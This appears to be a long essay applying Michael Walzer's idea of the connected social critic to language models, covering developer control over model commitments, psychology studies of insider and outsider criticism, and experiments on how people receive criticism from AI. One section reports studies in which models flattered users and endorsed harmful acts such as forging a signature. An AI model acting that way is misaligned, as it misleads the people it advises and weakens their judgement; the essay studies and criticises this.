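The draft riots of 1863 are Balfour's best example of what a loyal story can leave out. During the Civil War, a man with $300 could buy his way out of conscription, and poorer New Yorkers rioted. In *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer credits their resistance with establishing that some things are not for sale and that citizens deserve equal treatment. The rioters may have helped to establish this, but Walzer doesn't mention that they assaulted Black New Yorkers, destroyed their homes and burned down a Black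 orphanage.

Baldwin also saw loyalty override a critic's values in the case of the novelist William Faulkner, the subject of one of his essays. Faulkner had attacked the racism of his native Mississippi but wanted the North to go slowly. In 1956 he told an interviewer that, if it came to fighting, he would fight for Mississippi against the United States, even if it meant shooting Black people in the street. He later disowned the remark.

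Walzer's theory has room for Baldwin. Walzer thinks a member of the ruling class can become a critic by learning to see society as the oppressed see it, but an oppressed man who reports what he sees for himself counts just as fully. Amos accuses the rich of not grieving "for the hurt of Joseph", so his loyalty is to the whole people, including those whom the rest have hurt. Walzer also allows the prophet to tell his listeners a plausible story about which of their values *ought* to be fundamental, and a critic can do this without believing in a golden age. That answers part of Balfour's objection, but it means the critic partly makes the core he appeals to and can leave out the orphanage.

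A model may leave the orphanage out because it learned from many writers whose affection for New York tempted them to do so, even though it has no such affection itself. It also learned from the historians who put the orphanage back. Which version a user gets probably depends a good deal on the question. Someone who asks about the origins of equal treatment is likely to get Walzer's story, while someone who asks about the history of racial violence is likely to get the one that includes the orphanage.

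### Who can change a model's commitments

People also learn their loyalties from others. Walzer quotes the Italian writer Ignazio Silone, who said that revolutionaries begin by taking seriously the principles their teachers taught them, and then see that society ignores those principles. Silone's teachers couldn't take the lesson back once he had turned it against them, but a developer can take back what it taught a model.

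Askell and colleagues describe their document as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and aim to keep all other guidance consistent with it. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write some of the artificial examples from which later models learn. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Askell and colleagues don't specify who is in charge of changing the document or who has to approve a change. It also argues that it is far too early to make changes difficult, which is reasonable for a text that will need correcting. But in the meantime, anybody who relies on Claude's commitments is relying on the company to keep them in place. Anthropic's models also don't all have the same commitments, because the document covers general-access models and some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

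A business that uses the model can change less about it, but its changes take effect immediately. The document by Askell and colleagues lets businesses adjust many of Claude's defaults. A debate-practice site, for example, can ask for one-sided arguments. Users can make smaller adjustments within the limits the business sets. Anthropic generally gets the most trust under the document, followed by businesses and then users, though this isn't a strict ranking.

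Some of Claude's commitments are meant to hold even against the people who wrote them. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. Askell and colleagues want to know when Claude disagrees with them after genuine reflection, and they allow it to decline a task as a conscientious objector. This looks like loyalty, a commitment that survives disagreement, and within a conversation it may be. But a developer that dislikes a model's refusals can train the next version to have different ones, whereas an owner who sacks a theatre reviewer for refusing to praise his play leaves her opinion of it unchanged. Anthropic has given reasons not to retrain a model lightly in this way, and those reasons are the only protection the commitments have.

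### The ear of the prince

Walzer's rule that critics should keep their distance from power also covers the ambition "to whisper in the ear of the prince". A model probably has no such ambition, but the rule is about how closeness to power affects what a critic sees. A model is closer to its developer than a courtier was to a king, because the developer's training shapes its opinions from the start, while a courtier had formed some of his own before he came to court.

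In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany praises the constitution for its transparency, noting, for example, that it openly gives Anthropic's own interests a general precedence over those of users and of the businesses that deploy Claude. That precedence is narrower for criticism of Anthropic. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to take account of the legal and reputational harm that its own conduct could do to the company, but otherwise to assess Anthropic as candidly as it would anybody else, including when a user asks whether the company is behaving responsibly. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another firm, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

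This is a good rule, and outsiders can test it by asking the same questions about several companies and comparing the answers. Similarly, some newspapers employ an ombudsman to criticise them in their own pages, which works best when her contract prevents the editor from dismissing her over a column. A model has no contract, and the company it assesses also decides what counts as a candid assessment. Comparing the answers would not reveal a fault that the developer shares with all its rivals, such as building a dangerous technology too fast, if the model had been trained to see it as normal.

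In *The Company of Critics*, Walzer writes that the connected critic "has no authority because he has no distance". Balfour takes this to mean that such a critic can't enforce his judgements, and also objects that connection is itself a kind of authority, which a critic can use to serve the powerful. Models instead get authority from seeming distant, because people assume that a machine has no side. That assumption also makes them useful to anyone who wants to pass off a partisan judgement as a neutral one.

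The person talking to a model also has a little power over it, because she decides whether to come back, and companies notice when people don't.

### "Speak unto us smooth things"

Prophets had the same problem. Isaiah reports that the people say, "Speak unto us smooth things", and Walzer adds that the professional prophets of courts and temples commonly did. In the first book of Kings, four hundred prophets promise King Ahab a victory. Ahab hates Micaiah, the one prophet who never tells him anything good, and has him locked up, then goes into battle and is killed. The four hundred prophets' promise gave him no information about the battle, because they would have made it whatever was going to happen.

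In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often AI systems tell people what they want to hear and how this affects them. They gave 11 models 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and where the forum had decided that the writer had, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. They counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On average, the models approved of what users did 49% more often than people did. They endorsed 47% of the harmful acts and sided with the writer in 51% of the forum cases.

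The forum figure is weaker evidence than it seems. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models could answer only that the writer was in the wrong or was not, so a model answering at random would have sided with the writer about half the time. Since the forum had ruled against every writer in the set, we can't tell from the figure whether the models were flattering people or judging badly. The ordinary requests are better evidence, because the models answered freely and the researchers could compare them with human advisers. The researchers tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025. Companies have released many newer models since, so today's rates may be quite different.

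The effects on people probably depend less on the particular model. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, and registered their plans in advance:

| Experiment | What participants did | Change in feeling "in the right" after approval | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and tone (804 people) | Imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply, either warm or machine-like | +2.04 | −1.45 |
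| Approval and source (801 people) | Did the same, but were told that a person or an AI had written the reply | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat (800 people) | Discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are in points on a seven-point scale, and compare people who received approval with people who received disapproval. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval. Neither a friendly tone nor the source of the reply affected how far people's judgements moved, although people trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it.

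People also rated the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many gave it the authority of a neutral adviser, describing it as objective, fair or honest, although it always took the user's side. In the experiment that varied the source, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

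Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of the comparison. In the live chat, they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat whatever the user had done as justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified. Both verdicts were fixed regardless of the facts, so the second version would have condemned somebody who had behaved perfectly well. The experiments therefore show that people move towards a confident verdict, but not that honest criticism would have left them better off. That does seem likely for the imagined disputes, where the forum had decided that the poster was at fault.

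Cheng and colleagues explain the flattery by saying that companies train models to give replies that please users immediately, and have no incentive to stop. This flattery involves no loyalty to the user. A friend who is loyal to her in Barry's sense, caring what happens to her, would sometimes tell her to ring her brother and apologise. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person, which makes the model a poor critic of any dispute in which it hears only one side.

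Walzer asks why people copied down and kept Amos's words, even though his message wasn't smooth and most of his listeners didn't do what he urged. If the crowd at Beth-El had rated the sermon that afternoon, Amos would probably have scored lower than the court prophets. The experiments measured what people thought of a reply within minutes of reading it, and companies often train models on similar ratings. Cheng and colleagues want developers to aim at longer-term outcomes instead. A rating given a month after the quarrel might well favour a franker model.

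### Critic, civil servant or flatterer

Developers' published rules forbid flattery. Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to flatter people or tell even white lies, and they want it to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* supports this strictness, while accepting that many good people tell white lies. It quotes part of Anthropic's reasoning, that honesty matters even more for Claude than for a person because of Claude's influence on society. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its own models, similarly told models not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own. It also ranked OpenAI's instructions above those of businesses, and businesses' instructions above those of users.

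The same documents discourage uninvited criticism. Askell and colleagues list lecturing and moralising when nobody has asked among the faults of an overcautious assistant. That advice is sensible when a user wants help with a eulogy for a difficult father. But Walzer's critics were hardly ever invited. A rule against uninvited moralising would have stopped Amos from condemning the merchants who were waiting for the Sabbath to end so that they could sell grain.

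The constitution's reticence extends beyond political opinions. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* observes that the document mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, apart from restricting conduct that nearly every functional society condemns. Those restrictions are very close to Walzer's minimal code. A model under these rules has as much knowledge of a society's traditions as Amos had of Israel's, but on public matters it is instructed to limit its own judgements to roughly the range Jonah had in Nineveh.

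The human role that best fits these instructions is probably that of a civil servant. A British civil servant serves governments of any party and gives ministers frank advice in private. If she thinks a policy is wrong, she tells them, and then carries it out, asks for other work or resigns. She doesn't leak it to the newspapers. Askell and colleagues ask for much the same from Claude, which may object through legitimate channels or refuse to take part. For now, they want it to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. The role is honourable, and ministers with good civil servants hear a lot of criticism. But that criticism comes privately from people who work for them, whereas Walzer's critic speaks in public to other members of the society.

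Few people seem to want an AI system to tell them how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, at most about 25 conversations in the sample. People more often asked where candidates stood. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting this, but it is plausible, and people asking such questions need a system that answers as a civil servant would.

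Reticence does have a drawback. In the sycophancy study, Cheng and colleagues looked for a neutral reply to compare with approval and disapproval, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A man who describes how he got his mother to change her will, and asks only for help with the paperwork, may conclude from a polite and useful answer that he has done nothing wrong. So a model that never criticises uninvited can end up flattering people unintentionally. Askell and colleagues leave room for judgement in such cases, and a good civil servant would say something about the mother before helping with the paperwork.

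So the answer depends on what the user asks. A model that follows its instructions acts as a critic when a user asks whether she treated her sister fairly, but as a civil servant when she asks whether her country treats refugees fairly. It becomes a flatterer whenever its training to please outweighs its training to be honest.

### Whose principles

A civil servant can be neutral because an elected government makes the decisions, but a model's principles come from a company nobody elected. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, calls this the "political community deficit". He argues that people accept an authority partly because it shares their particular community's meanings and arguments, and that a private firm drafting universal principles can't supply this, however thoughtful the principles are. He proposes that the public in each jurisdiction draft a constitution through hearings,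 citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that developers be required to use it in training every leading model that operates there, whether a government or a company runs it. He also proposes special courts for AI. He calls the proposal a thought experiment, since it assumes that AI will transform power in society and that training on written principles works.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. A company can learn a lot from such surveys, but they give users no say over a model's principles, and users so widely scattered don't form a community that could hold the model to those principles.

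Abiri's proposal would come closer to giving a model somebody to be loyal to. A model that used a Danish constitution in Denmark would be bound by principles that Danes had argued over and could change without waiting for a company in California. Its criticism of Denmark would then start from something the country had professed, as Walzer thinks criticism should.

But a constitution drafted by the public would mostly reflect the majority, and Said and Baldwin were both writing against majorities. Baldwin could have predicted the principles that an assembly of white Southerners would have drafted for a model in 1955. The model would have to do what Walzer recommends to human critics and hold the majority to the larger meaning of its own words, and a public constitution would help only if it left the model free to do that. In a dictatorship the government would run the consultation, and the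 model would be in the position that Amaziah wanted for prophets at Beth-El, a shrine that belonged to the king.

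## How people receive criticism from members and outsiders

Walzer expects people to listen more readily to a critic from their own group than to an outsider, and he supports this mainly with stories about prophets and intellectuals. Since 2002, social psychologists have tested a very similar claim. They write a critical comment about a group and show it to members, telling some that a fellow member made it and others that an outsider did.

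### The same words from an Australian and a foreigner

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians a script in which an Australian or a foreigner made positive or negative comments about Australia. Participants tolerated criticism from the Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from the foreigner. University students reacted the same way to comments about university students. A further experiment traced the difference to participants seeing criticism as more legitimate and constructive when it came from a member. Psychologists call this pattern the intergroup sensitivity effect.

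People can react very differently to the same criticism depending on whether they think a member or an outsider is making it. The University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004) describes a follow-up study in which the speaker called Australians uncultured, intolerant of Asians and racist towards Aborigines. When participants thought the speaker was Australian, most agreed and only 5% strongly disagreed. When they thought the speaker was English, half strongly disagreed and few agreed. They also liked the English critic less.

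Participants in these experiments typically rate how constructive a comment is, how threatening or insulting it is, how likeable its author seems and how angry it makes them. These ratings cannot show whether Australians really are racist or uncultured. The comment is equally accurate in both versions because the wording is the same.

The participants' reaction could still be rational. An Australian has presumably seen more of Australia than an English visitor has, so an Australian's word might be better evidence about the country.

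### Knowing a country without belonging to it

Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested whether foreign critics meet defensiveness because they lack experience of the country. They varied how well the foreign critic knew Australia. Foreigners who had lived and worked there for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. In the statistical analysis, the critic's nationality affected people's judgements through how constructive they thought the criticism was meant to be, not through how experienced they thought the critic was. A lack of experience could, however, count against Australian critics.

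So knowing a community didn't help these critics with an audience that saw them as outsiders. The historian of the Welsh mining village could expect much the same reception there as a tourist. A language model that has read a great deal about Australia is in the historian's position, if Australians think of it as an outsider. The imaginative effort that Walzer asks of outsiders may well improve their criticism, but their listeners can't see that effort.

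This result is limited because participants read a short description of the critic and never met the critic. A foreigner who has lived in a town for ten years has neighbours, and some of them know whether she wishes the place well. The experiments measured reactions to a stranger whose experience was only described, not to Simmel's stranger, who came and stayed.

*Shooting the messenger* reports that the quality of the argument affected how people responded to insiders but made no difference for outsiders, so outsiders may be unable to overcome their disadvantage by arguing better. This is discouraging, because participants could have checked the outsiders' reasons for themselves and apparently didn't. Even a sensible suspicion of outsiders' motives wouldn't justify ignoring the difference between a good argument and a bad one.

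### What people will give up

People give up nothing when they rate a criticism, so researchers have also looked at what people do. Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, gave 118 University of Wyoming students five minutes to answer a comment and then solve as many anagrams as they could. The comment complained that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity, which the researchers thought might be fair, since Wyoming is thinly populated and ethnically homogeneous. Students who thought it came from Colorado State University, a nearby rival, spent an average of 129 seconds on their answer, against 90 seconds for those who thought a Wyoming student had written it. The students who thought it came from the rival then solved fewer anagrams, 3.7 against 5.2.

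Psychologists usually express such a difference as *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. For time spent writing, *d* was 0.64. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one answering the Colorado critic would have written longer about two times in three.

The students agreed with the comment about equally whoever had made it. But about a fifth of those answering the Colorado student criticised the critic personally, for example by saying that the commenter was the closed-minded one, compared with only 3% of those answering a Wyoming student. This is rather like how Walzer thinks people accept and discount an enemy's criticism. In a second experiment, however, students in Konstanz who read that Europeans were old-fashioned and arrogant agreed less when the writer was American.

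People were less willing to spend time on outsiders when the alternative was more attractive. When the Konstanz students could watch a funny cartoon after they finished writing, the difference in writing time fell to about 22 seconds. When each solved anagram earned a ticket in a draw for a $30 voucher, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared in two further experiments when participants had a chance to praise some other virtue of their group, as if they had already done enough to defend it.

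Thürmer and McCrea (2018), in *Beyond motivated reasoning*, ran five experiments with 787 people and found that group members were willing to pay to punish outside critics. Group members also excluded these critics from a pool of research participants and rejected more of their offers in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The effect held when all five experiments were pooled, but it was moderate. According to Thürmer and McCrea (2025), in *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism*, studies of this kind usually find an effect size (*d*) between about 0.63 and 1.0 on ratings, such as how arrogant a critic seems, whereas the 2018 experiments found about 0.27 for behaviour.

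### Bystanders who take offence

People may react this way because they are defending a group they value, or because they are enforcing a general rule against criticising groups you don't belong to. Bystanders' reactions help to distinguish these explanations, because an American who reads a Briton's complaint about Australians has no group of his own to defend.

In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) preregistered the prediction that bystanders might disapprove of outside critics, but that only committed members of the criticised group would pay to punish them. Instead, bystanders punished outside critics too, and the effect was larger among bystanders than among members of that group, both in ratings and in behaviour. *Rules of engagement* found something similar in the Netherlands during the refugee crisis. People there preferred internal critics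 whichever group was the target, favouring ethnic Dutch critics of the Dutch and Middle Eastern critics of refugees.

On the second explanation, the outsider's offence is much like meddling, and the audience objects on somebody else's behalf. This matters for Walzer, who thinks the connected critic gets a hearing partly because of what he shares with his listeners. A Canadian who prefers a Japanese critic of Japan to a Chinese one shares no more with the first than with the second, so what they share does not explain the preference.

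The rule may not hold everywhere. *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* (Thürmer, McCrea and Beck, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far, with 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read two comments about their own nation and two about another. In each pair, one writer belonged to the nation criticised and the other did not. Participants then gave each writer between zero and twelve tickets in a draw for about $50. They received five tickets themselves plus half the number they awarded, so giving a writer none instead of twelve left them with six fewer.

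| Effect of the critic being an outsider (*d*) | Canada | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own nation criticised: comment seems less constructive | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Own nation criticised: fewer tickets awarded | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Another nation criticised: comment seems less constructive | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Another nation criticised: fewer tickets awarded | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

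Chinese participants punished outsiders who criticised China, but as bystanders they treated outside and inside critics alike when it came to tickets. Thürmer and colleagues conclude that they were mainly defending their own group. That fits the table, but one would then expect the effect to grow with how strongly people identified with their country, and it didn't reliably do so.

The effects in the table are also much smaller than those earlier studies reported for ratings. The comparison is rough, because here every participant judged both kinds of critic. But Thürmer and McCrea observed in 2021 that most of the classic experiments were too small to be reliable. Small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the gap between 5% and half of the Australians is probably near the upper end of what a critic should expect.

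The comments were hardly social criticism. One says that people from the country in question are dim-witted, another that they cheat in sport and education, and a third that they are rude and lazy. None gives a reason or appeals to anything the nation professes, whereas Amos's complaint about the cloaks did both. The insider's version also said "we" where the outsider's said "they". Someone who writes that he is ashamed of how dumb "we" are includes himself in the insult, so the wording may explain some of the difference in how people received the two versions.

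At least in Canada and Japan, the bystander results also cast some doubt on Barry's suggestion that outsiders can address their criticism to other outsiders. But Barry was thinking mostly of critics like the American abolitionists, who tried to rouse their own side. The bystanders in the three-country experiment belonged to neither the critic's nation nor the nation criticised, so the results don't show how Northerners would have taken a Northerner's attack on the South.

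### How solid the finding is

The effect has held up fairly well in recent years. Thürmer and McCrea's data paper cites two registered reports, whose plans journals review before anyone collects data. It also lists newer studies of vaccination, political division and eating meat. Meat-eaters, for example, rejected vegans' calls for a plant-based diet. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States*, by White, Bray and colleagues, also found the effect, and again the perceived legitimacy and constructiveness of the criticism explained it.

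Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of the whole field, and the one by Thürmer and McCrea covers only their own five experiments. They and their co-authors also did much of the work on behaviour. In a contrary result, Ma (2019), in *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism*, reported null effects of the critic's membership in an experiment with 457 people and put more weight on the audience and the message. Unusually, Ma also varied how accurate the criticism was, as rated by other people in a pilot study.

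### When membership stops helping

Insiders can lose any advantage they have. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* reports three experiments in which the advantage disappeared when people felt that their group was under threat. Threat made them suspicious of their own critics' motives. Reminding people of the importance of dissent and free speech made them more open to internal criticism again. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010) found in *United we stand* that the size of the advantage depends on whether the groups are in conflict. Belonging may therefore help a critic least during a war, when Sartre was writing and when a country may most need its critics.

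The audience also affects how people receive an insider's criticism. *Keeping it in-house* found that people judge a member more harshly for criticising the group where outsiders can hear, and in other experiments the insider's advantage disappeared when the criticism reached a large public. This is a problem for Walzer because his critics speak in public, and in a modern society outsiders can overhear nearly everything they say. His East European and Afrikaner dissidents were constantly open to the charge of repeating what the enemy said, and these results suggest that such a charge does discredit a critic within the group.

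A critic's earlier conduct matters too. Tarrant and Campbell, in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, found that people thought worse of insiders who criticised the group if those insiders had already departed from its norms. Such members are often the ones with criticisms to make. Walzer's critics stand only slightly apart from their group, but an audience may see the distance as greater than he does.

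Rösler and colleagues (2021) found that people also receive outsiders' criticism better when it concerns a group's competence than when it concerns its morality. A foreign engineer, for example, can expect some thanks for telling a city that its bridges are badly built. Walzer's kind of criticism is nearly all moral, so people are less receptive to it from outsiders.

However, criticism from insiders isn't always easier to take. When people are judged negatively as individuals rather than as a group, they can react more strongly if the judgement comes from an insider. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes an earlier experiment of this kind and suggests that people care more about what insiders think of them. This agrees with Walzer's explanation of why a neighbour's objection stings.

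Outsiders can make their criticism more effective by publicizing it. *Who says we are bad people* (2010) found that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism when doing nothing might make others think badly of them, which may be part of how Amnesty International gets results. Outsiders can also praise the group first. This made criticism across racial lines easier to accept in the United States, although an even mix of praise and blame did not.

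The most promising remedy, which follows from what Hornsey and Imani found about motives, is for critics to state their intentions. Hornsey and Imani had only measured what participants thought the critic intended, and participants who already disliked a critic might have assumed bad intentions for that reason. In the experiments on moral criticism, the people giving feedback stated their intentions. Whether they belonged to the participant's group then no longer made a significant difference, and participants found the feedback less unfair when the stated aim was to help than when it was to show moral superiority. Membership therefore seems to work largely as a sign of good will, and critics who can show good will in another way may need it less. But people who don't want to help can also say that they do, and an audience that hears this from every critic would have good reason to stop believing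 it.

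## How people receive criticism from AI

If belonging to a group works mainly as a sign of good will, a language model is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider. An Australian who reads a chatbot's complaint about Australia knows the chatbot isn't Australian, but she has no particular reason to treat it like an English visitor who looks down on her. Researchers have mostly studied how people respond to other unwelcome messages from AI, such as arguments against their opinions, moral advice, and checks on whether a company is keeping its promises.

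Some of these experiments give everyone the same text and change only the author's name, so any difference in response comes from what readers think of the source. Others remove the names and ask readers to compare texts written by people and by models, which tests how well the models write. Readers could prefer a model's text in the second kind of experiment and still rate a text lower in the first kind when it is attributed to a model.

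### Arguments from the other side

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which about 2,100 people read an argument against their own position on a political question. Only the named author of the argument varied. In two of the experiments, the question was universal healthcare. One attributed the argument to either ChatGPT or another participant (457 people), and the other to either ChatGPT or an expert on the subject (449 people).

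| Average rating of the source | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | An expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How biased it seemed | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| How informative it seemed | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| How intent on persuading it seemed | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

In the table, ChatGPT and the expert differ most in how hard each seemed to be trying to persuade. An expert who argues against you evidently looks like an advocate as well as someone who knows the subject.

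In one of the other two experiments, 529 people read an argument about vaccination. Those who thought it came from Google's chatbot Bard felt more receptive to it, and were more willing to share it and look for more information, than those who thought a social media influencer had written it. In the last experiment, 665 people read an argument about gun control from either an AI model or an advocacy group. Afterwards, those in the AI group felt a little warmer towards people on the other side than those in the advocacy group did (40.5 against 36.0 on a scale of warmth).

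Tormala explains in Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that we tend to assume human opponents are uninformed, biased and only trying to win, so we dismiss them, whereas we think AI knows a lot and takes no side. He adds that the experiments did not test whether the arguments were accurate, so people would presumably be just as open to a false criticism from AI.

People also seem to prefer AI when they can choose whom to ask. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports that a representative sample of 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In a second study, 284 people with a financial incentive to check political facts correctly preferred AI to supporters of the opposing party (*d* = 0.47) and even to supporters of their own (*d* = 0.23), though they thought all the sources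 equally competent. In a third study, 277 people did a shape-sorting task unrelated to politics. They still preferred AI to the other party's supporters (*d* = 0.19), but not to their own party's.

People don't treat the model quite like an insider, since they prefer it to insiders on political questions. They seem to regard it as outside the quarrel, as Italian cities regarded the judges they brought in from elsewhere. But hearing that her party has betrayed its principles is much harder on a person's pride than looking up a fact.

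Some evidence suggests that people will let a chatbot oppose them on a subject they care about. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most polarised political views. Across two experiments, participants became less polarised on the issue they discussed. But the chatbots argued about policies, and a person can change her mind about a policy without thinking any worse of her community.

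### Compared with whom?

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the same advantage for AI but found the opposite. They invited people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 to debate it with a chatbot. Some participants knew it was a chatbot, and others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions either way. The analysis covered 554 people, including a control group that had no such debate.

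Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 percentage points among people who knew they were debating AI, and by about 13 among those who thought their opponent was human. The estimated difference was 5.9 points (*d* = 0.30). Those who knew they were debating AI also thought their opponent less neutral (*d* = 0.52) and somewhat more threatening to their freedom and self-image. The 5.9-point difference may be a slight overestimate, because the researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their "human" opponent was human. The excluded people had similar beliefs, ages and education to the rest, but those who remained may have been more trusting.

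Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sources when their own health is at stake, and that the public has become warier of chatbots. Both explanations are plausible. Lu's experiments used Bard and another Google model, both since replaced, and people may have thought better of AI when those systems were new.

The experiments also compared AI with very different people. Lu and colleagues used an influencer and an advocacy group, which a reader who disagrees with them has some reason to distrust, whereas hardly anybody suspects a trainee social worker of having an agenda. Asking whether people trust AI more than humans therefore makes little sense without specifying which humans. AI does well when compared with an opposing partisan, but it may do worse than a harmless stranger who seems to have taken the trouble to talk.

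Telling people that a message comes from an AI often doesn't change its effect on them. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which messages about policies moved readers' support by an average of 9.7 percentage points. The effect did not differ significantly whether the label named an AI, named a human expert or was missing, although 92% of participants said they believed the label. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an earlier experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to an "expert". The sycophancy study by Cheng and colleagues found much the same for personal disputes.

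*Just the Facts* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that people listen to AI because they think it isn't trying to persuade them. In one version of its conversations about conspiracy theories, participants knew from the start that the AI would try to change their minds, and their confidence in the theory still fell by 9.1 points. The drop was about 1.8 points smaller than in the ordinary version. That difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the data do not rule out one as large as 6 points. People can evidently be persuaded by a critic they know is trying to persuade them, at least when the critic offers facts.

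### Upholding rules and making them

Much criticism consists of telling people that they have broken a rule they accepted. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, tested whether the public would rather have AI or a person do this inside a company. Participants read about a firm that had either a self-learning AI system or a human executive check its conduct against ethical standards, with the work described identically in both cases. They then rated how likely they were to buy from the firm on a seven-point scale.

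| Participants | What the checker oversaw | AI | Human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 259 people recruited online | Making athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| 203 Australian students | Producing milk | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| 193 Australian students | Making T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| 299 people recruited online | Ethics at a bank | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |

The ratings for the bank also include how appropriate participants found the checker's work. In that study, participants suspected the human of ulterior motives much more than the AI (4.36 versus 3.02), and Nyilasy and colleagues think this explains the preference.

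Nyilasy and colleagues used 601 more people to test the explanation that AI does better because people think its motives are clean. Half of them read that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines. If the explanation is right, this should shrink the AI's advantage. People who read about the bad record were much less willing to buy, but the AI kept a lead of about 0.3 points with or without it. Nyilasy and colleagues respond that participants still attributed worse motives to the human, so the story didn't make the two equally suspect. That is a fair reply, but it means the experiment didn't confirm the explanation.

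The human checkers were also executives whose firms paid them according to profits, which gave them a reason to cheat. People therefore had good reason to prefer any checker who didn't get the bonus. The results don't show that people would prefer a machine to an independent auditor, which would have been a fairer comparison.

The last study, of 302 people, replaced the executive with a human named Everett. Participants used a slider from 0 (Everett) to 100 (the AI) to say which would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply labour standards the company had already adopted, and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. The difference is real (*d* = 0.34), but without the bonus to count against him, people leaned slightly towards the human even for enforcing rules.

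The two groups also gave different reasons. Of those who considered the enforcement job, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered the job of setting standards. About half of the standard-setting group said that moral questions need a human being, compared with a third of the enforcement group.

People are more willing to let an AI model point out that a rule has been broken than to let it say what the rule is for. Amos, Walzer's example of a connected critic, did both. He condemned lenders who kept a poor man's cloak past sundown, and he made an argument about the purpose of the Sabbath, which is the one Walzer admires. A critic who only checks whether rules have been broken can't tell a community that it has misunderstood them.

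These participants all judged as customers. None was a supplier that the AI had removed from the list, and a person can be happy for a machine to watch executives without wanting it to watch her.

### Moral advice, with and without reasons

*AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a moral Turing test in which 286 American adults read ten pairs of answers to questions such as whether it is wrong to wear a ripped T-shirt to your mother's funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one answer in each pair and a college-educated adult wrote the other. Before they knew who had written the answers, readers generally thought GPT-4's were more virtuous and more trustworthy. When they then learned that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified the computer's answer about 80% of the time, mostly from its length and choice of words.

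A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. A stronger human writer doesn't seem to have changed the result much. In another blind test, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, readers preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time over that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times ethics column. These results are from the early days of chatbots, and it is now well known that models write fluently about ethics. They don't show how readers would have received the same advice if they had known who wrote it.

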